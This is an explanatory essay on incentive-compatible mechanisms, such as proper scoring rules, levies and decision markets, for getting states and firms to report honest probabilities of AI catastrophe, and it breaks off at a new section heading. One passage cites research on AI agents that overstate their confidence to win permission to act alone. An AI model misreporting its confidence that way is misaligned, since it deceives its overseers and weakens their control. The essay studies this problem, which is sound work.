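# Incentive-compatible mechanisms for eliciting honest beliefs about catastrophic AI risk

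## Why states and firms misstate AI risk, and what an honest mechanism needs

In economics, a mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns participants' reports into a decision and a set of payments. It is incentive-compatible if each participant does best for itself by reporting truthfully. An auction is a mechanism in which bidders report what a painting is worth to them, and the rule determines who gets it and at what price. Other mechanisms cover things that a group must buy together or go without, such as a flood barrier. If people expect to pay according to the need they report, they have a reason to understate it.

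Suppose that governments or companies agree to contribute to the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) according to how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. This rule gives them a reason to understate the risk, even though it looks fair because those who fear the catastrophe most also gain most from preventing it. A government that reports a 10% risk must contribute more than one that reports 5%, and no outsider can check which figure it believes. Shading means reporting a lower probability than one believes in order to contribute less. The contribution may be money or restraint, so a company that plays down a danger to avoid delaying a product is also shading.

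### Safety as a public good

A public good is available to everyone, and one party's use of it leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) consider how far AI safety fits that description. Protection against a worldwide catastrophe fits it closely. If three countries pay to make advanced systems safer, a fourth that paid nothing is equally protected, and the three cannot exclude it. Other safety work fits less well. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, which gives states a reason not to share those measures.

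Where the description fits, markets supply too little safety. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, and each state or firm can hope to free-ride on what the others spend. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey of 272 experts, notes that safety benefits everyone, but a developer that slows down to invest in it puts itself at a competitive disadvantage.

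One exception is a "privileged group", an idea Blomquist and colleagues take from the economist Mancur Olson to describe actors with enough at stake to provide the good whatever the others do. A great power that feared AI enough might pay for everyone's protection. Whether any state is in that position depends on how much it values the protection, and so on how likely it believes a catastrophe is.

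### From a probability to a price

The most a participant should pay for a safety programme is roughly

probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens × share of the risk that the programme removes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to the United States. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Because this sum protects decades of remaining life, Jones spreads it over the 10 or 20 years in which the danger might arrive. The result is 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how effectively the money reduces the risk. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when they faced a mortality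 risk of about 0.3%.

His full model makes that allowance. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. The life a person expects to have left a decade from now is worth about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying the three (0.01 × 120 × 0.5) gives a willingness to pay of 0.6, or 60% of one year's GDP. Jones also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. It rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2% and falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. At 0.1%, the best level is zero, because even the first dollar buys protection worth less than a dollar.

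The weakest assumption is the one about effectiveness. Jones has no data to estimate it, so he varies it, along with the other inputs, across 10 million simulations with risks between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in a third of the simulations. These figures leave out future generations. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises baseline optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

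For mechanism design, how sharply justified spending changes with the stated probability matters more in these results than the amount of spending. A government that believed the risk was 1% but announced 0.1% would cut its justified spending from 15.8% of GDP to zero. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

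### Three states and one programme

An example with illustrative figures shows how those sums affect honesty. States A, B and C would each lose $10 trillion in an AI catastrophe. A believes the risk is 10%, B 4% and C 1%, where a state's belief is the estimate its government would act on if nobody were watching. A joint safety programme would cost $600bn and halve the risk. Each percentage point of believed risk adds $50bn to the programme's value to a state, so it is worth $500bn to A (10% × $10 trillion × ½), $200bn to B and $50bn to C.

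Together the states value the programme at $750bn, which is $150bn more than it costs. No state values it at the full $600bn cost, so none will pay for it alone. A would do so only if it put the risk at 12%. A loss of $10 trillion is low for a real catastrophe, since at $10 million a life it covers only a million deaths, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. The loss and the programme's effect are also common knowledge in this example, though in practice a government could misstate those too.

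### How far informed estimates differ

Beliefs of 10%, 4% and 1% are no further apart than those of real experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI specialists and skilled forecasters, conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For such a catastrophe by 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%.

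AI researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated the probability of a different outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the same question from 241 models, with a median of 10% and nine-tenths of the estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models trained on much the same text may well share errors, so this agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

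The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants, some of them experts in particular risks and the others "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the organisers, AI experts gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2.13%. The medians for extinction were 3% and 0.38%.

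If a state in the example adopted one of these medians as its own belief, the programme would be worth the following to it:

| Whose median | Outcome | Probability | Worth of the programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2.13% | $107bn | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 12% | $600bn | Hadshar |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, undated | 5% | $250bn | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
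| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | $100bn | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | $500bn | Forecasting Research Institute |

A government could cite one respectable source for $100bn if it wanted to pay little, or another for $600bn if it wanted to look alarmed.

Debate has not narrowed the range of forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament materially moved the other, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion. Track records do not settle who is right either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more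 badly, but accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

Individual estimates vary even more. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who called such figures a wild guess. Definitions also vary. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes his 25% as a chance of human extinction. The experts in the MIT survey judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, but $100bn of damage could count as a catastrophe in that survey. A state could therefore mislead without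 giving a false number, by choosing a definition that suits it.

### Lying in both directions

Suppose A, B and C agree to go ahead if the values they report add up to at least $600bn, and to split the cost in proportion to their reported probabilities. If all three are honest, A pays $400bn, B $160bn and C $40bn. If A reports 7% instead of 10%, its reported value falls to $350bn. B's is still $200bn and C's $50bn, so the total is exactly $600bn and the three still go ahead.

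| State | True value | Pays if all are honest | Net gain | Pays if A reports 7% | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500bn | $400bn | $100bn | $350bn | $150bn |
| B | $200bn | $160bn | $40bn | $200bn | $0 |
| C | $50bn | $40bn | $10bn | $50bn | $0 |

A saves $50bn, B and C pay it instead, and A gets the entire surplus. B can reason the same way. If B cuts its report to 2% while A reports 7%, the reported values total $500bn and the programme fails, although all three states would have gained from it if they had reported honestly.

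Fear of this collapse keeps A honest only if A thinks the collapse is fairly likely. Suppose A expects B either to tell the truth or to cut its report to 2%. If A is honest, it nets $100bn if B is truthful and about $38bn if B cuts, since the programme then survives with A paying more of it. If A reports 7%, it nets $150bn if B is truthful and nothing if B cuts. Reporting 7% is therefore the better bet for A unless it puts the chance of B's cut above about 57%.

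C's position is easier. If A and B report honestly, their values alone total $700bn, so the programme goes ahead whatever C reports. C is not pivotal, meaning its report does not change the joint decision. It can report zero, pay nothing and still get its $50bn of protection.

A participant can gain by overstating the risk when its report affects what the group does but not what the participant owes. Suppose the programme still halves the risk but costs $900bn, which the three states have agreed to split equally. They value it at $750bn in total, so it is not worth buying. But A values it at $500bn and would owe only $300bn. If A reports 13%, the reported values reach $900bn and the programme goes ahead. A gains $200bn, B loses $100bn and C loses $250bn.

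Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that people make predictions to win attention and build reputations as well as to guide decisions. An AI company has a motive to state a high probability of catastrophe, since this makes its product sound powerful and may bring rules that bind its rivals. It also has a motive to state a low one to help fend off rules that bind the company itself. These motives do not show that any particular estimate is insincere, and a mechanism must work without anyone having to judge sincerity.

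### Why a bill based on the report alone fails

The obstacle behind these cases has a short proof. Let a participant believe the probability *b* and report *r*. Write *V*(*b*) for what the programme is worth to it, *D* for the decision (1 if the programme goes ahead, 0 if not) and *T*(*r*) for its bill. Its payoff is

*D* × *V*(*b*) − *T*(*r*).

If the report does not alter the decision, the first term is the same whatever the participant reports, so the participant can do better only by making *T*(*r*) smaller. Because *T* does not depend on *b*, the participant sends the same lowest-bill report whatever they believe. With a bill of $50bn per reported percentage point, A, B and C all report zero. If the bill fell as the report rose, say as a reward for taking the danger seriously, all three would report 100%.

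A schedule of charges based on reported risk makes honesty the best choice at every belief only if every report carries the same charge. A participant who believes the risk is 10% must not gain by reporting 4%, so the bill for reporting 10% can be no higher than the bill for reporting 4%. A participant who believes the risk is 4% must not gain by reporting 10%, so the bill for reporting 4% can be no higher than the bill for reporting 10%. The two bills must therefore be equal, and the same holds for any other pair of reports. A flat charge removes the reason to lie, but it gives participants no positive reason to tell the truth and no longer ties what they pay to what they believe.

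This proof does not strictly apply to the proportional rule, because under that rule A's report can stop the programme, but over most of the range that matters A's report has no such effect. If B and C are honest, the programme goes ahead whenever A reports 7% or more. Between 7% and 10%, A's report changes only the bill, so A chooses the cheapest figure in that band.

A mechanism therefore needs some further way to reward honesty. Payments can depend on what later happens, so that a participant who reports a false probability loses money on average. They can also depend on other participants' reports, if a participant's own belief helps it predict those reports. Or the decision can depend on the reports closely enough that a participant who lies loses something it wants. Personal prices set by each state's marginal value are meant to work this way.

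### Four tests

A mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. A weaker guarantee is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each participant when the others are honest. This guarantee can fail once one participant suspects another of misreporting. The proportional rule provides neither, since A gains by reporting 7% even when B and C tell the truth.

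Sovereign states can also refuse to take part, and companies can move, so a mechanism has to satisfy a participation constraint, meaning that each participant must be at least as well off inside the mechanism as outside it. If A or B refuses to join, the remaining two value the programme at less than $600bn and it does not go ahead, so either of them should accept any terms that leave it a gain. The programme can go ahead without C. Under honest proportional sharing, C nets $10bn as a member, but it would net $50bn by staying out while A and B carried on.

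The mechanism also needs budget balance, which means that the payments collected equal the cost, with no deficit or surplus. Even a surplus causes problems. Charging each state the full value it reports would raise $750bn from honest states for a $600bn programme, and someone would have to decide what to do with the extra $150bn. Refunding it in proportion to the states' reports would change what each state gains by lying.

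The last test is whether participants can make the payments. Textbook mechanisms assume that participants can pay whatever the rule demands and will still be there to pay it. A fine of several trillion dollars may exceed what a government could or would pay, and no court can collect from a state that refuses. Timing is a harder problem. The usual way to hold forecasters to account is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but as Harford remarks, waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is the death of everyone. A state that wrongly reported a low risk would face its penalty only after the catastrophe, when nobody would be left to collect it. Bets and contracts that depend on outcomes therefore need to pay out on a settlement event, which is something observable that falls short of the catastrophe but is informative about it.

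## Paying for accuracy with proper scoring rules

A payment that depends only on the report gives a forecaster no reason to be honest. A scoring rule bases the payment on both the stated probability and whether the event then occurs. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximises its expected payment by stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if any other statement has a lower expected payment. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that the first such rules came about two decades before the first work on mechanism design.

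Some natural-looking payment rules reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster who reports the probability *r* earns *r* dollars if the event occurs and 1 − *r* dollars if it does not. State A, which believes the risk is 10%, would expect 82 cents from an honest report (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.90) and 90 cents from a report of zero. Under this linear rule, anyone who believes the probability is below 50% maximizes their expected payment by reporting zero.

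### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The Brier rule, which dates from 1950, penalises the square of the error. With a weight of *k* dollars, a forecaster who reports *r* pays *k*(1 − *r*)² if the event occurs and *kr*² if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* therefore expects to pay *k* times

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The squared term is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise, so an honest report is the only best one, which makes the rule strictly proper. Honesty is also a dominant strategy because nobody else's report enters the calculation.

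With a weight of $100bn, if A honestly reports 10%, it pays $81bn if the catastrophe occurs and $1bn if it does not, or $9bn on average. If A reports 4% instead, it pays $92.2bn if the catastrophe occurs and $0.2bn if it does not, or $9.36bn on average. The lie costs A $360m on average, which is the weight times the square of the six-point error.

Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster pays −*k* ln *r* if the event occurs and −*k* ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. The derivative of the expected penalty is *k*(*r* − *p*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is zero only at *r* = *p*, so this rule is strictly proper too. It penalizes errors about rare events more heavily. At the same weight of $100bn, A's report of 4% costs it about $3.4bn on average. A forecaster who reports zero owes an infinite amount if the event occurs. Schlag and colleagues note that experimenters therefore have to cap the penalty, and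 that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

These two rules belong to a family that McCarthy described in 1956 and Savage in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version. Treat the score as a reward, so that a penalty is a negative reward, and let *G*(*p*) be what an honest forecaster with belief *p* expects to receive. A rule is proper exactly when *G* is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards or is straight, and the payments take the form

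*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*) if the event occurs,

*S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*) if it does not.

The proof is easiest to see on a graph of a forecaster's expected reward against its belief. Each report gives a straight line, because belief only sets the weights on two fixed payments. Under the formulas above, the line for report *r* touches the curve *G* at *r*. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so a forecaster with belief *p* cannot do better than to report *p*. Conversely, under any rule that makes honesty best, an honest forecaster always receives the highest of the available lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so the honest forecaster's expected reward is a convex function of its belief.

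A forecaster who misreports a belief by a small amount *d* loses, in expectation, about half the curvature of *G* times *d*². The Brier rule has a curvature of 2*k* everywhere. The logarithmic rule has a curvature of *k*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 11*k* at a belief of 10% and 101*k* at 1%. A designer who cares about small probabilities can therefore choose a rule that penalizes misreporting them more heavily.

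### What a levy does to the report

Suppose A, B and C also each pay a levy of $20bn for every percentage point they report. Honest reports of 10%, 4% and 1% would raise $300bn, half the cost of the $600bn programme, and a flat charge could cover the rest. Suppose too that the programme goes ahead whatever they report, and that the Brier rule scores them on the event they are forecasting.

If the levy is *c* per unit of probability, a state with belief *p* chooses *r* to minimise

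*k*(*r* − *p*)² + *kp*(1 − *p*) + *cr*.

Setting the derivative, 2*k*(*r* − *p*) + *c*, to zero gives the best report:

*r* = *p* − *c*/(2*k*),

or zero if this is negative. A state shades by the same number of percentage points whatever it believes, so the levy wipes out low estimates first.

A levy of $20bn per percentage point is $2 trillion per unit of probability. Limiting the shading to one percentage point requires a *k* of $2 trillion ÷ 0.02, or $100 trillion. The table shows the outcome for this weight and lower ones.

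| Brier weight | Shading | A reports | B reports | C reports | A's penalty if the catastrophe occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10tn | 10 points | 0% | 0% | 0% | $10tn |
| $20tn | 5 points | 5% | 0% | 0% | $18tn |
| $50tn | 2 points | 8% | 2% | 0% | $42tn |
| $100tn | 1 point | 9% | 3% | 0% | $83tn |

At the highest weight, a state that honestly reported 10% would owe $81 trillion if the catastrophe occurred and $1 trillion if it didn't. The larger figure is eight times what the catastrophe costs a state in the example, and more than twice the annual output of the United States. A fixed refund could reduce both figures, but it would leave the $80 trillion gap between them, which is what deters shading. Even with that gap, A gains by shading its report by one point, because it saves $20bn of levy and adds only $10bn to its expected penalty.

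The logarithmic rule is cheaper, limiting A's shading to one percentage point with a weight of about $16.4 trillion. At that weight, B and C would report about 3.6% and 0.9%, so each state would shade its report by roughly a tenth of its belief. A state that honestly reported 10% would still owe about $38 trillion after a catastrophe.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derive the same formula with the sign reversed. They study AI agents that report their confidence in an action and benefit when high reported confidence gets them permission to act alone. Under the Brier rule, an agent overstates its confidence by the weight on autonomy divided by twice the weight on accuracy. They also prove that the number of observations needed to detect a distortion of size Δ grows as 1/Δ². Detecting a one-percentage-point distortion therefore takes on the order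 of 10,000 scored forecasts. An overseer of software agents may well collect that many, but an overseer of governments forecasting a single catastrophe gets only one.

### Cancelling a known stake

A designer who knows what a forecaster stands to gain from a report can deduct that gain from the forecaster's payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, applies this idea to a decision-maker who consults an expert with an interest in the decision. In his example, a mayor asks for a rain forecast before choosing between the park and a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision that results from the report. The deduction cancels the gain, so only the score influences the report. He proves that every compensation rule that makes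 honesty best has this form.

The $900bn programme that A wanted its partners to help buy shows how the compensation rule works. A would owe $300bn, and it had a reason to report 13% instead of 10% so that the programme would go ahead. Suppose someone can establish afterwards whether the danger was real, meaning that a catastrophe would have happened without the programme. If it was real, the programme saves A $5 trillion on average, a net gain of $4.7 trillion. If it was not, A has wasted $300bn. The rule charges A $4.7 trillion in the first case and refunds it $300bn in the second. At a belief of 10%, the expected charge is $200bn ($470bn less $270bn), which equals A's expected gain from the programme. A then no longer cares whether the programme goes ahead, so any Brier penalty is enough to make it report 10%.

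But A then keeps none of the programme's benefit, so it has little reason to take part. Boutilier's stronger participation condition requires that the expert do at least as well as if the decision-maker had taken the expert's favourite decision. Meeting this condition can require paying the expert as much as the largest difference the decision could make to it, which here is $4.7 trillion. Boutilier advises decision-makers to consult experts who share their interests, have small stakes, or can be compelled to answer. Governments facing a catastrophe have enormous stakes, and nobody can compel them. The subsidy also rises in proportion to the number of experts.

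The designer sets any levy on reports, so the stake it creates is also known. Compensation can remove an interest that comes from outside the mechanism, but cancelling the stake created by a levy means refunding the levy. A state's contribution would then no longer rise with the risk it reports, which is what the levy was meant to achieve.

In practice the designer would have to estimate a state's stake. Boutilier assumes the designer knows only that each decision's value to the expert lies within a range of width δ. If the designer always uses the same point in that range, such as the middle, the expert can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under a Brier rule with weight *k*, misreporting a probability by *d* lowers the expert's expected payment by *kd*², so no lie larger than √(δ/*k*) can be profitable. With a range $100bn wide and a weight of $100 trillion, the bound is about 3.2 percentage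 points. Reducing it to one point would take a weight of $1,000 trillion.

That bound is for the worst case, and Boutilier shows how to spend less. A misreport harms the decision-maker only if it changes the decision, so the penalty has to be steep only near the threshold where the decision changes. For the $900bn programme, that threshold is a report of 13% from A, if B and C are honest. The decision-maker is also nearly indifferent close to the threshold, so it loses little if a small lie there changes its decision. This would be acceptable to a group that wanted only a yes or no, but a group that bills each state according to its report needs accuracy across the whole range.

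### The expected bill must be concave

In all these cases, a state's net payment because of its report *r*, including levy, score and refund, is *T*(*r*, 1) if the event occurs and *T*(*r*, 0) if it does not. When the decision is fixed, so that the report affects only this payment, honesty is best at every belief only if −*T* is a proper score. Making one component proper is not enough if another component gives the state a reason to misreport.

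The convex-function result now applies with concave functions in place of convex ones. For each report, the expected bill is a straight-line function of the state's belief, and an honest state pays the lowest expected bill available at its belief. The minimum of a set of straight lines is concave, meaning that it is straight or bends downwards. So *B*(*p*), the expected bill of an honest state with belief *p*, must be concave, and a designer can implement any concave *B* by using its tangents as the bills.

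Concavity restricts how a group may share the cost. State B's belief of 4% lies a third of the way from C's 1% to A's 10%, so B's expected bill must be at least two-thirds of C's plus one-third of A's. If A expects to pay $400bn and C $40bn, B must expect to pay at least $160bn. These amounts are proportional to the states' beliefs, so the group cannot charge the most worried states a progressively higher rate. It cannot exempt the least worried either. If a state that sees no risk owes nothing and A owes $400bn, C must owe at least $40bn. The spending levels that Jones calculated violate this condition because they are zero at a risk of 0.1% and 8.3% of GDP at 0.5%. Concavity would require at least 1.7% of GDP at 0.1%.

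The tangent form also fixes when the money falls due. Where the curve is smooth,

*T*(*p*, 1) − *T*(*p*, 0) = *B*′(*p*).

The extra amount a state pays if a catastrophe occurs equals the rate at which its expected bill rises with the probability it assigns to the catastrophe. For the expected bill to rise by $20bn per percentage point, the state must owe $2 trillion more if the catastrophe occurs than if it doesn't.

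This suggests a better design than the levy. Each state would pay $2 trillion if the catastrophe occurs and nothing otherwise, whatever it reported. A then expects to pay $200bn, B $80bn and C $20bn, just as under the levy with honest reports. Because the report does not affect the charge, no state gains by misstating its beliefs, and adding even a small Brier penalty makes honesty strictly better. However, the money arrives only after the catastrophe, too late to build the programme. Collecting the stake in advance, as in a prepaid bet, changes who holds the money, but something must still settle the bet.

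### What money is worth after a catastrophe

The proofs so far treat a dollar as worth the same whether or not the event occurs. After a catastrophe the state may not exist, or its currency may buy little. Suppose money then keeps a fraction λ of its value. A forecaster with belief *p* gives the payment after the event a weight of λ*p* instead of *p*, and gives the other payment its usual weight of 1 − *p*. Dividing both weights by their sum turns them back into probabilities, so the forecaster behaves exactly like an honest one whose belief is

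*r* = λ*p*/(λ*p* + 1 − *p*).

This holds for every strictly proper rule, since the derivation assumes only that honesty is best under the rule. The forecaster reports its true odds multiplied by λ. A's belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If money keeps a tenth of its value, those odds become 1 to 90, and A reports about 1.1%. B would report about 0.4% and C about 0.1%. If money keeps half its value, A reports 5.3%. When λ is zero, any belief short of certainty leads to a report of zero.

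A designer who knew λ could correct the distortion by dividing the payments due after the event by λ. If λ were 0.1, the honest state's $81 trillion penalty would become $810 trillion. The designer could instead leave the payments alone and calculate each state's belief from its report. Neither correction is possible at λ = 0, because all the states then send the same report. λ is also hard to know, because estimating it means guessing what conditions would be like after a disaster. It could even exceed one. A state that survived a limited catastrophe and had to rebuild might value a dollar more than before, and if it valued a dollar twice as much, it would report a belief of 10% as 18%.

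Limits on the penalties that can be collected cause a similar failure even for catastrophes far less severe than extinction. Suppose the largest enforceable penalty is $1 trillion, which caps the Brier weight at the same amount. The levy could then be no more than $200m per reported percentage point if shading is to stay within one point. Honest reports from all three states would raise $3bn of the programme's $600bn cost.

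### Risk aversion and the laboratory evidence

Proper rules are also designed for forecasters who care only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under the paper's version of the Brier rule, an honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 either way, and an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer it.

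For a rare catastrophe, this pull towards 50% means overstating the danger. At a weight of $100 trillion, an honest A faces a penalty of $81 trillion if the catastrophe happens and $1 trillion if it doesn't. If it reports 20%, those penalties become $64 trillion and $4 trillion. Its average penalty rises by $1 trillion, but its worst-case penalty falls by $17 trillion. So a penalty heavy enough to curb shading may lead a cautious government to overstate the risk, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

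A designer who knows a forecaster's attitude to risk can adjust the payments to account for it. Liu and Saona do so for a standard type of risk aversion with a single known parameter. They also find that, apart from payments that ignore the report and some latitude when a forecaster claims certainty, a rule that works at every value of that parameter must pay one fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it does not. Such a rule elicits only whether the forecaster thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, and A, B and C would all truthfully answer no.

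The usual solution is to vary the forecaster's chance of winning a prize instead of the amount paid. Hossain and Okui describe one version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the forecast's squared error is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and a smaller prize otherwise. A more accurate forecast raises the chance of the larger prize without changing either prize, so the forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't affect which report is best. But each prize must be worth the same whether or not the catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe would reduce the prizes' value, the λ distortion returns in full.

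In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. They told students the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for instance 2 in 10, and asked them to report the chance of red. The prize was $8. Because the students knew the true probability, any other answer was a false report. All participants heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but the experimenters varied how much else they knew about the incentives.

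| What participants saw | False reports, true chance 50% | False reports, true chance 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who could see the incentives lied more. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports in the group given full figures on the incentives were false and shifted towards 50%, against 5.8% in the group given no figures. Another group received no figures at the start but saw their winning chances after each round. The share of false reports in that group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data and confirmed the bias towards 50%.

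A false report lowered the chance of winning only slightly. When the true chance was 80%, participants who reported it honestly won the prize 84% of the time, and those who reported 70% won it 83% of the time. The false report also raised the chance of winning if the unlikely outcome happened from 36% to 51%, which some participants evidently found attractive. Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the false reports came from trouble combining the two chances of winning into one, and a further 37% from some other feature of the incentives.

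A finance ministry can do the arithmetic that some of the students could not, so we cannot infer from this evidence how governments would behave. The evidence does weaken the case for relying on small differences in expected payment, though none of the probabilities that the experimenters told the students was as low as A's 10%. Simpler methods may work as well. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, compared incentivised methods with plain unpaid questions online and found that the theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. But the participants, unlike a state with a levy to pay, had nothing to gain from a particular answer.

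### Forecasts about the option not taken

The levy calculations assumed that forecasts could be checked against whether the catastrophe happened. But A, B and C are forecasting the risk without the programme, which they will never observe if they build it. If no catastrophe follows, the programme may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

The designer can partly fix this in the example, because everyone knows that the programme halves the risk. The designer can treat a report of 10% as a forecast of 5% with the programme in place, and score that. But halving the forecast also halves the error, so the Brier penalty for a lie falls to a quarter of its size. Keeping the shading to one point then takes a weight of $400 trillion instead of $100 trillion. And if the states disagree about how well the programme works, the designer can't tell whether a bad forecast misjudged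 the danger or the programme's effect.

The problem is worse when the group uses the forecasts to choose an action. Suppose a forecaster believes that one safety programme has a 30% chance of success and another has a 10% chance, and the group will adopt whichever has the higher reported chance. If the forecaster is honest, the group adopts the better programme and the average Brier penalty is 0.21*k* (0.3 × 0.7 × *k*). If the forecaster says that the better programme cannot work, the group adopts the other one, whose failure is easier to predict, and the average penalty falls to 0.09*k*. The false forecast isn't penalised because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains, forecasts about decisions that nobody carries out are void.

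Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that when the decision-maker takes the action with the highest stated chance of success, no scoring rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically has good incentive properties. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but proved that no rule works for a market of several traders, because a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) clearly explains a solution found by Yiling Chen and co-authors. The decision-maker picks an action at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each score by the probability of the action picked. If an action with a 1% chance is picked, its score is therefore multiplied by 100. This makes the forecaster's expected score the same as if the decision-maker had tested every forecast. The decision-maker can still give the best action a chance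 close to 100%.

Under this method, the three states would agree to build the programme with a probability of, say, 99% and otherwise leave it unbuilt. On average they would lose only $1.5bn, or 1% of the $150bn surplus. But if the draw came out against building, all three would be better off ignoring it, and no outside authority could enforce it. The penalties in that case would be a hundred times larger, raising the $81 trillion to $8,100 trillion. The method also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. Lovén and colleagues point out that it cannot be used when forecasters have their own stake in the decision, as states do when their survival depends on it.

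*Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) addresses the same conflict in experiments by identifying questions that researchers can ask without distorting a person's choice. Suppose someone answers a multiple-choice question and then earns a reward for predicting whether the answer was right. A person unsure of the right answer may deliberately pick one that is obviously wrong and confidently predict that it is wrong. Pęski and Stewart show that researchers can always avoid this by asking how much people expect to earn from their choice, or for a suitable rescaling of that amount, whereas asking how likely they are to be right often does not work.

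In the three-state example, the chance of a catastrophe after the state's own choice passes this test, because the catastrophe is the only uncertain part of the state's payoff. The result ensures that the reward for the answer does not distort the state's choice, but a state whose bill rises with its answer still has a reason to understate the chance.

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*, remove the restriction on questions by adding more questions. Under their counterfactual scoring rule, a person reports what they would have expected under every available action and is penalised for the squared error of each answer. The total penalty does not depend on the action the person took, so it gives them no reason to change that action. The states would be asked how likely a catastrophe is with the programme and without it.

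To score both answers, the researcher must know how each action would have turned out. This is often easy in a laboratory, where the researcher has everyone's test results and can calculate what a participant would have earned under another payment scheme. If a catastrophe does not happen, however, the designer has no comparable record for determining whether it would have happened without the programme. The designer would have to score that forecast against something other than the outcome, such as the other states' reports.

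## Scoring reports against other reports when no outcome can be observed

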